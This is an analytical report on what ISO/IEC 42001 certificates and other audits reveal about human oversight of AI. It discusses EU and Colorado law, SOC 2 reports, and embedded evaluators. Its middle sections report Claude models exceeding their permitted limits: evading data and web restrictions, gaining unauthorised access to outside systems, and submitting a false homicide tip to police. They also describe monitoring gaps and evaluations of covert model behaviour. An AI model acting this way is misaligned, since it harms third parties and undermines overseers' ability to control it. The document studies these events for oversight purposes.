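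Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races about equally often. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time (Norton, 2026, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*). Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations.

Differences in the choices participants faced probably explain much of the gap between 55% and 90%. In the Washington experiment, the qualified candidates were equally good, so following the AI did not mean picking a worse candidate in any single case, and it gave people an easy way to decide. In the European experiment, applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, and participants had their own opinions about what mattered.

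Bias is also very hard to audit when candidates are equally qualified, because each choice is defensible on its own. An auditor could sample 25 of a recruiter's decisions, find a good reason for each and miss that the recruiter had almost always left out candidates of one race. To catch this, someone has to compare totals by group, and a procedure for reviewing individual files doesn't assign that work to anyone.

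An auditor also needs to know the right answers to test reviewers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that nobody can show that a machine biased a person's decision without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. On questions of fairness, people may disagree about the right decision, and the accepted answer may change over time. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove automation bias.

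The lender is better placed to test accuracy. It could take old applications from borrowers who repaid their loans, remove the names, and put the applications in the queue marked as refusals. Officers should reverse most of these refusals. But the test would leave out the kinds of applicants the lender has always refused, since the lender never learned whether they would have repaid.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

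Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a review that rarely works can do harm, even if it catches a few mistakes. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that they require oversight that people generally can't provide. The policies then make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to a person in the process. They also let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for what the algorithms do.

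On this argument, whether review helps or harms depends on what would have happened without it. Officers working without a model might, for example, wrongly refuse 600 applicants a year. A new model might wrongly refuse 1,000, and reviewers might reverse 200 of those refusals. Compared with using the model alone, review prevents 200 wrongful refusals a year. But if managers adopted the model only because they could promise human review, 800 people a year are wrongly refused instead of 600.

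Human oversight sometimes does work. An article in The Parliament Magazine gives the examples of drivers who took over from a self-driving car in time and child welfare staff who corrected bad algorithmic advice. But its authors also ran an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. They want the AI Act to require tests of human oversight to identify which reviewers can do the job.

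Green's own remedy is similar. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both to public review before adoption. The main difference is that Green would keep an algorithm out of use until the evidence exists, whereas a testing requirement could allow it to run during the tests.

Green's argument concerns government policies, but a certificate could have the same effect in business. A bank's purchasing department may approve an AI product because the supplier is certified, and stop asking who checks the outputs. ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses Green's concern, since an organisation must verify that the controls it relies on are effective. But the organisation also decides what counts as effective, and the public has no say.

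### What happened at Anthropic

Anthropic has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025, so its published incidents can help test whether oversight works outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server through a software flaw, getting around restrictions on data and web access, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

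In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

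Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

For the test, Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Someone checking the model's actions against that list might have found no breach, even though the problem would have been immediately obvious to a reviewer who asked whether an AI should be sending tips to the police.

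Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier, more serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did. The search missed a batch of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That batch contained the fourth case, from January. An auditor who visited at the start of August would have seen a completed investigation with three incidents.

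Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 90 years of full-time work, so human oversight on this scale depends on how well an AI system chooses what people see. The scan found the four known cases again and no others as bad. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a scan that catches only 70% of such cases would find all four about a quarter of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it widened the search.

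METR's staff also assessed Anthropic's broader safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

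The same reasoning applies to the lender. If its model rarely makes mistakes, the lender will wrongly refuse few applicants even if the officers never read a file. A low rate of wrongful refusals is then evidence about the model rather than the officers' oversight, and the rate may rise when the lender replaces the model.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing. Unlike an ISO auditor, they did not interview staff or sample records. They could still reach a view on monitoring because they were asking whether it would detect a dangerous model, not whether it followed Anthropic's own plan.

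OpenAI also lists ISO/IEC 42001 certification. An outside review of the company found that some training runs had not been monitored, and OpenAI says they now are.

### Whether these gaps count against the certificates

On the critical reading, the certificates failed to do what a customer would most want, which is to reveal gaps in oversight. Both companies had gaps in monitoring, a basic part of human oversight, and the public learned about them from the developers' own reports and from outside evaluators. Anthropic's certificate was in force throughout, and nothing about it would have led a customer to expect that a model could contact the police and that the company could take 81 days to tell customers.

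The first argument in the audits' defence is that the public descriptions of these certificates mostly concern products, so the auditors may never have had reason to examine the internal tests where the incidents happened. If so, the incidents are weak evidence about the quality of the audits, though they do count against reading the certificate as covering everything the developer does with AI.

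A management system is also supposed to find and correct faults, and Anthropic's response closely resembles what clause 10.2 requires after a nonconformity:

| Required step | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Correct the fault | It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations |
| Deal with the consequences | It notified the affected organisations and agencies |
| Look for similar cases | It scanned 481 million transcripts |
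| Prevent a repeat | It is changing how it trains its models, and it built a classifier that blocks suspicious actions and alerts a person |
| Check that the action worked | It will keep access off until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour |

The classifier comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which followed the security incidents. These steps are good evidence that Anthropic investigates faults once it knows about them. A company that wanted only a clean record could have kept quiet about a tip that the police had already discarded as spam.

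Whether the certificate contributed at all is much less clear. Anthropic presents its October report as an addition to the system cards it publishes with new models and to the risk reports required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own framework for managing severe risks. It might have responded the same way without ISO/IEC 42001. Comparing Anthropic with uncertified developers wouldn't settle the question, because a developer that neither looks for such incidents nor publishes them would appear to have fewer.

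Correcting faults afterwards is also not enough, because human oversight includes being able to stop a system. The January intrusion went unidentified for about seven months. Nobody at Anthropic stopped the false tip, and it did little harm because the police site had marked it as spam. If a model deleted a hospital's records, even an excellent investigation three months later would not restore them.

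If internal evaluations are within the certificate's scope, Anthropic's auditor could check this directly at the next surveillance audit. For each incident, the auditor could ask when the model acted, when a person first noticed, and when Anthropic told those affected. A long delay before anyone noticed would point to weak monitoring, and a long delay after that would mean staff knew and took too long to act.

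## What legal weight a certificate carries

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can help a company show that it took care, but it does not prove that the company met a legal duty of human oversight. In the European Union, that duty comes from Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires measures that the standard leaves optional. In the United States, Colorado passed a law that would have let companies defend themselves by following the standard, but repealed it before it took effect.

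### What Article 14 requires

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. Most of the duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to take, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

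If the lender buys its scoring model, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. If the lender builds the model itself, it has the duties of both provider and deployer.

| What Article 14 requires | Closest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Does it bind a certified organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Consider oversight requirements during development (B.6.1.3) | No |
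| Match oversight measures to risk, autonomy and context | Choose controls for the risks the organisation has assessed (6.1.3) | Yes, but the controls need not include oversight |
| Enable overseers to understand the system's limits and monitor it for faults | Competent staff (7.2) and system monitoring (A.6.2.6) | Competence does; monitoring does unless excluded |
| Enable them to stay aware that people tend to over-rely on outputs | Train overseers in the instructions and their duties (B.9.3) | No |
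| Enable them to interpret outputs correctly | Evaluate whether people can interpret the outputs they use (B.6.2.4) | No |
| Enable them to disregard, override or reverse an output | Give people authority to override decisions (B.9.3) | No |
| Enable them to intervene, or to stop the system safely | Plan for failures, which can include turning features off (B.6.2.7) | No |
| Have two people confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control | None | No |

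Suppose a certified vendor sells the lender a model that displays only the word "refuse" and immediately sends the applicant a letter. The credit officers can't interpret the output or override it before it takes effect. The model would probably fail Article 14, but the vendor could still hold a valid certificate, even if it had left all the guidance on oversight out of its management system.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable people to oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", but doesn't set a share of mistakes they must catch. A model that gives clear reasons for its decisions and has a working override and a stop button could comply even if the lender's officers agreed with every refusal. The lender might then be in breach of Article 26, but only if the officers lacked competence, training, authority or support. Compliance with the Act would therefore be better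 evidence that officers can intervene than a certificate would be, but neither would show how often they intervene correctly.

### A different object and a different idea of risk

Article 14 applies to each high-risk system separately, whereas the certificate concerns the organisation. If a vendor sells ten high-risk products and one has no override, that product breaches the Act however well the vendor manages the other nine. An auditor who sampled three of the ten at random would have a 70% chance of missing the faulty one.

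The Act and the standard also treat risk differently. ISO/IEC defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative, and connects it to the organisation's objectives. Under the standard, the lender has to consider harm to applicants but can weigh it against the cost of employing credit officers. Article 14 of the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the Act, the lender could argue that a small risk needs only light oversight, but not that good oversight would cost too much relative to its interest income.

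Under the Act, the lender also has much less say over whether its model counts as risky. As Dhiman explains, the Act mostly assigns a system to a tier by checking its intended purpose against a list. This protects applicants from a lender that would choose risk criteria to suit itself, but a list can miss dangerous uses. A developer's internal coding agents, for example, may not fall under any of the Act's listed high-risk uses, so Article 14 might not apply to them. A conscientious developer could still choose to include those agents in its AI management system and commit to monitoring them, so the standard can cover some systems that the law does not.

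Certification auditors should give some attention to the legal duties that apply to an organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI policy that commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements, and it lists legal requirements among the external issues that can be relevant. However, clause 4.2 lets the organisation decide which requirements of regulators and other interested parties it will address through its AI management system. The lender could leave Article 26 to its legal department, and an auditor would then have less reason to examine how the lender meets it.

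### How a standard gains legal force in the EU

Since 1985, EU product laws have often set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Ombudsman describes. For the AI Act, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including human oversight and quality management.

A standard gains legal force under the Act once the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal of the European Union. It is then a harmonised standard that gives a presumption of conformity. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, authorities must presume that a high-risk system built to such a standard meets the Act's requirements, though only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The European Commission's *General FAQ* says public authorities then bear the burden of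 disproving conformity.

For example, a regulator might suspect that credit officers can't make sense of a vendor's scores. If the vendor had followed a cited standard on human oversight, the regulator would have to show that the system still fell short. Without such a standard, a vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would still have to make its own case, perhaps with tests in which officers explained a sample of scores.

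### Whether the EU has cited ISO/IEC 42001

CEN approved the standard as EN ISO/IEC 42001 on 13 March 2026 "without any modification", and national standards bodies had until September to adopt it. The "EN" prefix means that it is a European standard, not that the Commission has accepted it as a way to comply with the AI Act. There is no sign that the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal for that purpose.

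The Commission says in its FAQ that ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation set up an AI management system, but that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the EU AI Act requires. It also says that a cited standard comes with an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements. The contents list of EN ISO/IEC 42001 shows no such annex. In July 2026, four months after CEN approved that standard, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described a different standard as the first to support the Act.

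That standard, EN 18286, exists because Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The system must keep their products in line with the Act, whatever objectives they set for themselves. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes what the Commission asked for, including documentation, resources, clear responsibilities for managers and staff, and consistency with the other standards planned for the Act, such as the one on human oversight.

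CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The annex to that decision and any later amendments show whether another standard has been added.

*Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) reports that a 2023 analysis by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, found that ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion standards on impact assessment and certification bodies don't directly address the Act's specific requirements. The analysis predates the final text of the Act, but the Commission's more recent FAQ agrees with it about ISO/IEC 42001.

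Pötsch still considers the standard a useful foundation and proposes that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security build a national standard on it, with the Act's requirements added. A vendor that already has an AI management system could reuse its document control, internal audits and staff training for EN 18286, but would still have to meet the requirements its existing system doesn't cover.

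The standard that matters most for Article 14, prEN 18229-3, is unfinished. CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover human oversight together with logging and transparency, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, but later gave it this separate part. Public comment on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to CEN/CENELEC's German catalogue entry.

| Standard | Subject | Status | Presumption of conformity with the AI Act |
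|---|---|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Approved March 2026 | No sign of one |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers | Cited October 2026 | Yes, for the requirements it covers |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; comments closed October 2026 | Not as a draft |

Providers can comply with Article 14 without a harmonised standard, but they have to work out for themselves what evidence will satisfy an authority. EN 18286, a quality management standard, solves only part of this problem. *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a notice on CEN-CENELEC's website about the consumer group ANEC, says the standard addresses human oversight among other subjects. But a sound quality management system doesn't establish that a particular model has a usable override.

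### When the duties start to apply

The lender has no duty under Article 14 or Article 26 yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation signed in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

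The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to systems already on the market or in service on the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that starts using a model in March 2027 and doesn't change its design might never come under Article 14 for that model. The vendor could also keep selling the same model to other lenders without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

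A certificate issued in December 2026 can therefore run until December 2029, two years after the lender's duty for credit scoring begins, even though the initial audit took place before that duty applied. A surveillance auditor in 2028 could ask how the lender had prepared for the change, but a customer who looked only at the certificate's expiry date wouldn't know whether anyone had asked.

After December 2027, it's possible that no outsider will have checked the lender's model against Article 14 either. Among the uses in Annex III, the Act currently involves outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems, so the provider of a credit model assesses its own product. This makes an ISO/IEC 42001 audit more valuable, because it may be the only time an independent person looks at how the vendor works. But only bodies designated under the Act can carry out the Act's outside assessments,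 and accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give a certification body that status.

### Colorado's repealed defence

In the United States, Colorado came closest to giving the standard legal weight. Its 2024 AI Act required organisations to take reasonable care when they used AI for important decisions about people. They could show this with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's AI framework, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Dhiman adds that the Act recognised both that framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which a defendant can prove to avoid liability. A certificate would have been convenient evidence that a company followed the standard.

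No company used the defence in court, because the 2024 Act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower law, SB 26-189, to replace it. Baker Botts, another law firm, says the new law repeals the earlier provisions entirely. The compliance vendor GLACIS (2026) concludes that following ISO/IEC 42001 is no longer a defence written into Colorado law. GLACIS still recommends following the standard, so it has no obvious reason to play it down.

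Colorado's new law relies more on specific duties than on management frameworks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Developers will have to give deployers instructions for monitoring and human oversight. People who receive an unfavourable decision will sometimes have a right to human review and reconsideration, although the privacy group EPIC points out that the law exempts many industries. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

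If the law covers the lender and a refused applicant is entitled to human review, a person must reconsider the application. The lender can't satisfy that right by showing the applicant a certificate. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), complying with the new law is also no defence under other applicable laws, such as those against discrimination.

Colorado's repeal also shows how quickly a company can lose such a defence. Before relying on one in another state, a company should check whether the statute names ISO/IEC 42001, requires anything beyond following the standard, and is still in force.

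### What a certificate can do in a dispute or a tender

Suppose an applicant complains that the lender's model wrongly refused a loan and that nobody reviewed the refusal properly. The lender can use its certificate to show that it had assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and let an outside auditor examine its management system. This is reasonable evidence of general diligence, and it could help the lender argue that a missed review was an isolated lapse, particularly if its internal audits had found few others.

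The certificate does little to show what happened to this applicant. To show that, the lender needs the file, the officer's decision and reasons, and perhaps the time the officer spent on it. If the log shows that the officer confirmed the refusal after two seconds, the certificate could make the lender's position worse. The lender wrote a procedure requiring officers to read every file and told an auditor that they followed it, so the applicant can use that procedure to show what proper care required.

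In a tender, the certificate mainly saves time. Bright Defense, another compliance vendor, says in *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* that ISO/IEC 42001 has become a requirement for suppliers in large companies' purchasing reviews. If the product is within the certificate's scope, a buyer can reasonably ask fewer questions about whether the supplier has an AI policy, trains its staff or audits itself.

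The buyer still has to ask about the product. A lender choosing a scoring model would want to know whether officers can see the reasons for a score, whether a reversal takes effect immediately, and how to switch the model off. The lender could write the answers into the contract, so that a missing override would be a breach even before Article 14 applies. It also keeps its legal duties when it buys from a certified supplier, just as Alberta's schools kept theirs despite PowerSchool's promises.

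## Which other checks give evidence of oversight in operation

A buyer who wants to know whether people oversee a supplier's AI in practice can ask for more than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Accountants test companies' controls over several months, and outside researchers have begun working inside AI developers. These checks can examine daily operation more closely than a certification audit does, but none of them covers all four claims about oversight: that a procedure exists, that staff follow it, that it works, and that it applies to the system in question.

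### SOC 2 Type 2 reports

Business customers of software companies often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. For a Type 1 report, the accountants assess the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, they also test operating effectiveness, meaning whether staff carried out the controls and whether the controls worked as intended over a period, usually three to twelve months.

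Customers can normally read the full report if they sign a confidentiality agreement. It lists the controls, the accountants' tests and any exceptions. Suppose the lender also reviews refusals for a partner bank, and gives the bank a Type 2 report for January to December. The report might show that the accountants inspected 25 refusals from across the year and found no record of a review for 2 of them. The bank would then know that officers skip some reviews, whereas an ISO auditor who found the same gaps would tell only the lender.

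A Type 2 report can therefore be good evidence that staff follow a procedure. It is weaker evidence that the procedure works, because the accountants could count a file as reviewed even if an officer signed it without reading it. The company also writes its own controls, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and only security is compulsory. A review of AI decisions fits best under processing integrity, so the bank should check that the report covers that category.

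A SOC 2 report also covers only the systems in its scope. PowerSchool's report left out the portal that the intruder used. A report on the products that OpenAI lists as covered is unlikely to describe who oversees the agents that OpenAI's own engineers use.

### AIUC-1 and tests of AI agents

AIUC-1 is the AI Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents. The company, a start-up, also sells insurance for them. According to Manimbo and Sigman, the standard draws on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's framework, and combines governance requirements with technical testing. One aim is to keep agents' decisions explainable and reversible even when the agents carry out real transactions.

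Testing an agent can reveal things about its behavior that no document would. If a company's rules say that its customer-service agent must get a person's approval for refunds above $500, a tester can pose as an angry customer, demand $5,000 and see whether the agent asks for approval. The test would show whether the request reaches a person, but not whether that person reads it before clicking "approve".

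The standard's backers have a commercial interest in it. The AI Underwriting Company gains if companies want certified and insured agents, and Manimbo and Sigman's firm, Schellman, sells audits of AI governance. But an insurer loses money when an agent it has insured causes an expensive accident, so it has a reason to want demanding tests. This reason is weaker for harms that rarely lead to a claim, such as a wrongly refused loan.

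### METR's staff at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company lets outsiders examine this information and publish their conclusions.

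Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and a level of access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in categories of sensitive information agreed in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories.

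An outside investigation can involve far more staff time than a certification audit. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's first large report from inside Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and involved about fifteen interviews. That is nearly 140 working days, compared with the 17.5 auditor days that Sensiba's table gives for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit of a company with several AI roles and 126–175 people working on AI. METR also spent that time on a single question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

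According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

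Redactions don't always have this effect. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope lists only products for customers would give no evidence about those internal agents.

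### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
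| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that monitors may have missed | Its findings, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and gaming of the grading | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

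Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms of the arrangement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that nobody watches the monitoring alerts at weekends, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence, such as a log of unanswered alerts, to publish that. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

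Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use at least one internal-only model, read models' raw written reasoning, and review many transcripts of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, but the public will learn nothing from the pilot about internal-only models.

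Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers.

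Even restricted access can produce evidence that a certification audit probably would not. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does such evaluations, but the argument is sound. If METR searches a training run and finds fifty serious misbehaviours, and OpenAI's monitors flagged only thirty of them, the result is direct evidence of how well the monitoring works. The share the monitors caught could be lower still, since METR may have missed some misbehaviours too.

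### Grades of assurance

A customer who hears that outsiders "assessed" a developer can't tell whether they used its chatbot for two weeks or had access to its records for two years. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference explicit:

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
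|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; mostly outside access to one system | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, logs and interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
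| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, which could all benefit if developers adopted such audits.

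On this scale, an audit must reach at least AAL-2 for auditors to find out whether staff follow procedures. At AAL-1, they take the company's own statements largely at face value. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors interview staff and sample records across a management system, as at AAL-2, but they do so in days and don't have to test the AI model, so the audit doesn't fit neatly at any level.

Brundage and colleagues also want a finding to lapse automatically when something it depends on changes. If the lender replaced its model, a finding that its officers catch the old model's mistakes would lapse, but the lender's ISO certificate would normally stay valid.

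### What certification bodies could add

Some of these ideas could improve ISO/IEC 42001 certification without a new standard. Certification bodies could start by requiring clients to publish the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability, as SAP already does. An applicant could then see whether the certificate covers car loans. The applicant still couldn't tell the lender with strong review from the one with nominal review, because both list human review as a control in their statements. To make that difference visible, each lender would also have to publish how it measures the review.

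Publishing nonconformities would give customers more information but could lead auditors to record fewer of them. A client that expects bad publicity has another reason to choose a lenient certification body or to argue that a finding is only an "opportunity for improvement". Delaying publication might help. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. The lender could likewise have 60 days to correct a fault before the certification body publishes both the finding and the correction.

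Certification bodies could also make routine unannounced visits, rather than keeping them for complaints and similar triggers. Suppose officers rush through files on one working day in five, when the queue is longest. A visit on a random working day has a 20% chance of falling on one of those days, and with three such visits the chance that at least one does is 49%. If managers know the date of a visit, they can make sure the queue is short that day. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only at AAL-4, where auditors are looking for deliberate deception by a developer, but an unannounced visit to a review desk is much simpler than an audit of that kind.

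### Planting mistakes among the cases

An auditor could measure how many mistakes officers catch by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. Watching officers read files, even on an unannounced visit, won't show this.

Suppose that over several months the auditor adds 40 anonymised applications to the queue of proposed refusals, all from borrowers who repaid their loans. The officers know that tests happen but not which files are tests. They reverse 12 of the 40 proposed refusals, so the estimated catch rate is 30%.

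With only 40 cases, luck could have moved this figure a good deal. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of planted cases, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 40, the interval runs from 18% to 45%. More planted cases would narrow it:

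| Planted mistakes | Reversed | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11%–60% |
| 40 | 12 | 18%–45% |
| 100 | 30 | 22%–40% |
| 400 | 120 | 26%–35% |

Forty cases are enough for this decision. The lender with strong review aims to reverse 80% of mistakes. If its officers did so, the chance of their reversing 12 or fewer out of 40 would be less than one in a billion. If the model wrongly proposes to refuse 1,000 applicants a year, officers who catch 18% to 45% of those mistakes leave about 550 to 820 of the refusals standing.

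The auditor should also plant correct refusals, using old applications from borrowers who defaulted. Suppose officers reverse 2 of 40 of these, or 5%. If one proposed refusal in ten is wrong, the share of correct final decisions is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 88.5%. Without review it would be 90%, so by this measure the officers are probably making decisions slightly worse.

The auditor should select the planted cases, because the lender can choose easy ones. The interval also treats the 40 results as independent, although they may depend heavily on which officer reviewed each file. If four officers received ten files each, the same total of 12 reversals could come from one officer who reversed nine and three who reversed one each. The lender also has to remove each planted file before anyone sends out a letter or a loan.

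At ten minutes per file, the officers would need a little over 13 hours to review 80 planted cases, and the auditor would need time to choose the cases and compare the results. That is a modest amount of work for a business that reviews 10,000 refusals a year, and the test would produce a figure that the lender could print next to its certificate.

### Costs, secrecy and consent

Closer checks of AI developers cost far more. A large developer can afford $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, but a small company that sells one AI product probably can't.

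Outside evaluators also create security risks, because each one that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models through METR's account, and in May others tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers saw no sensitive information in either case, but calls both incidents near-misses. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, which lowers this risk but makes the auditors more dependent on the company they examine.

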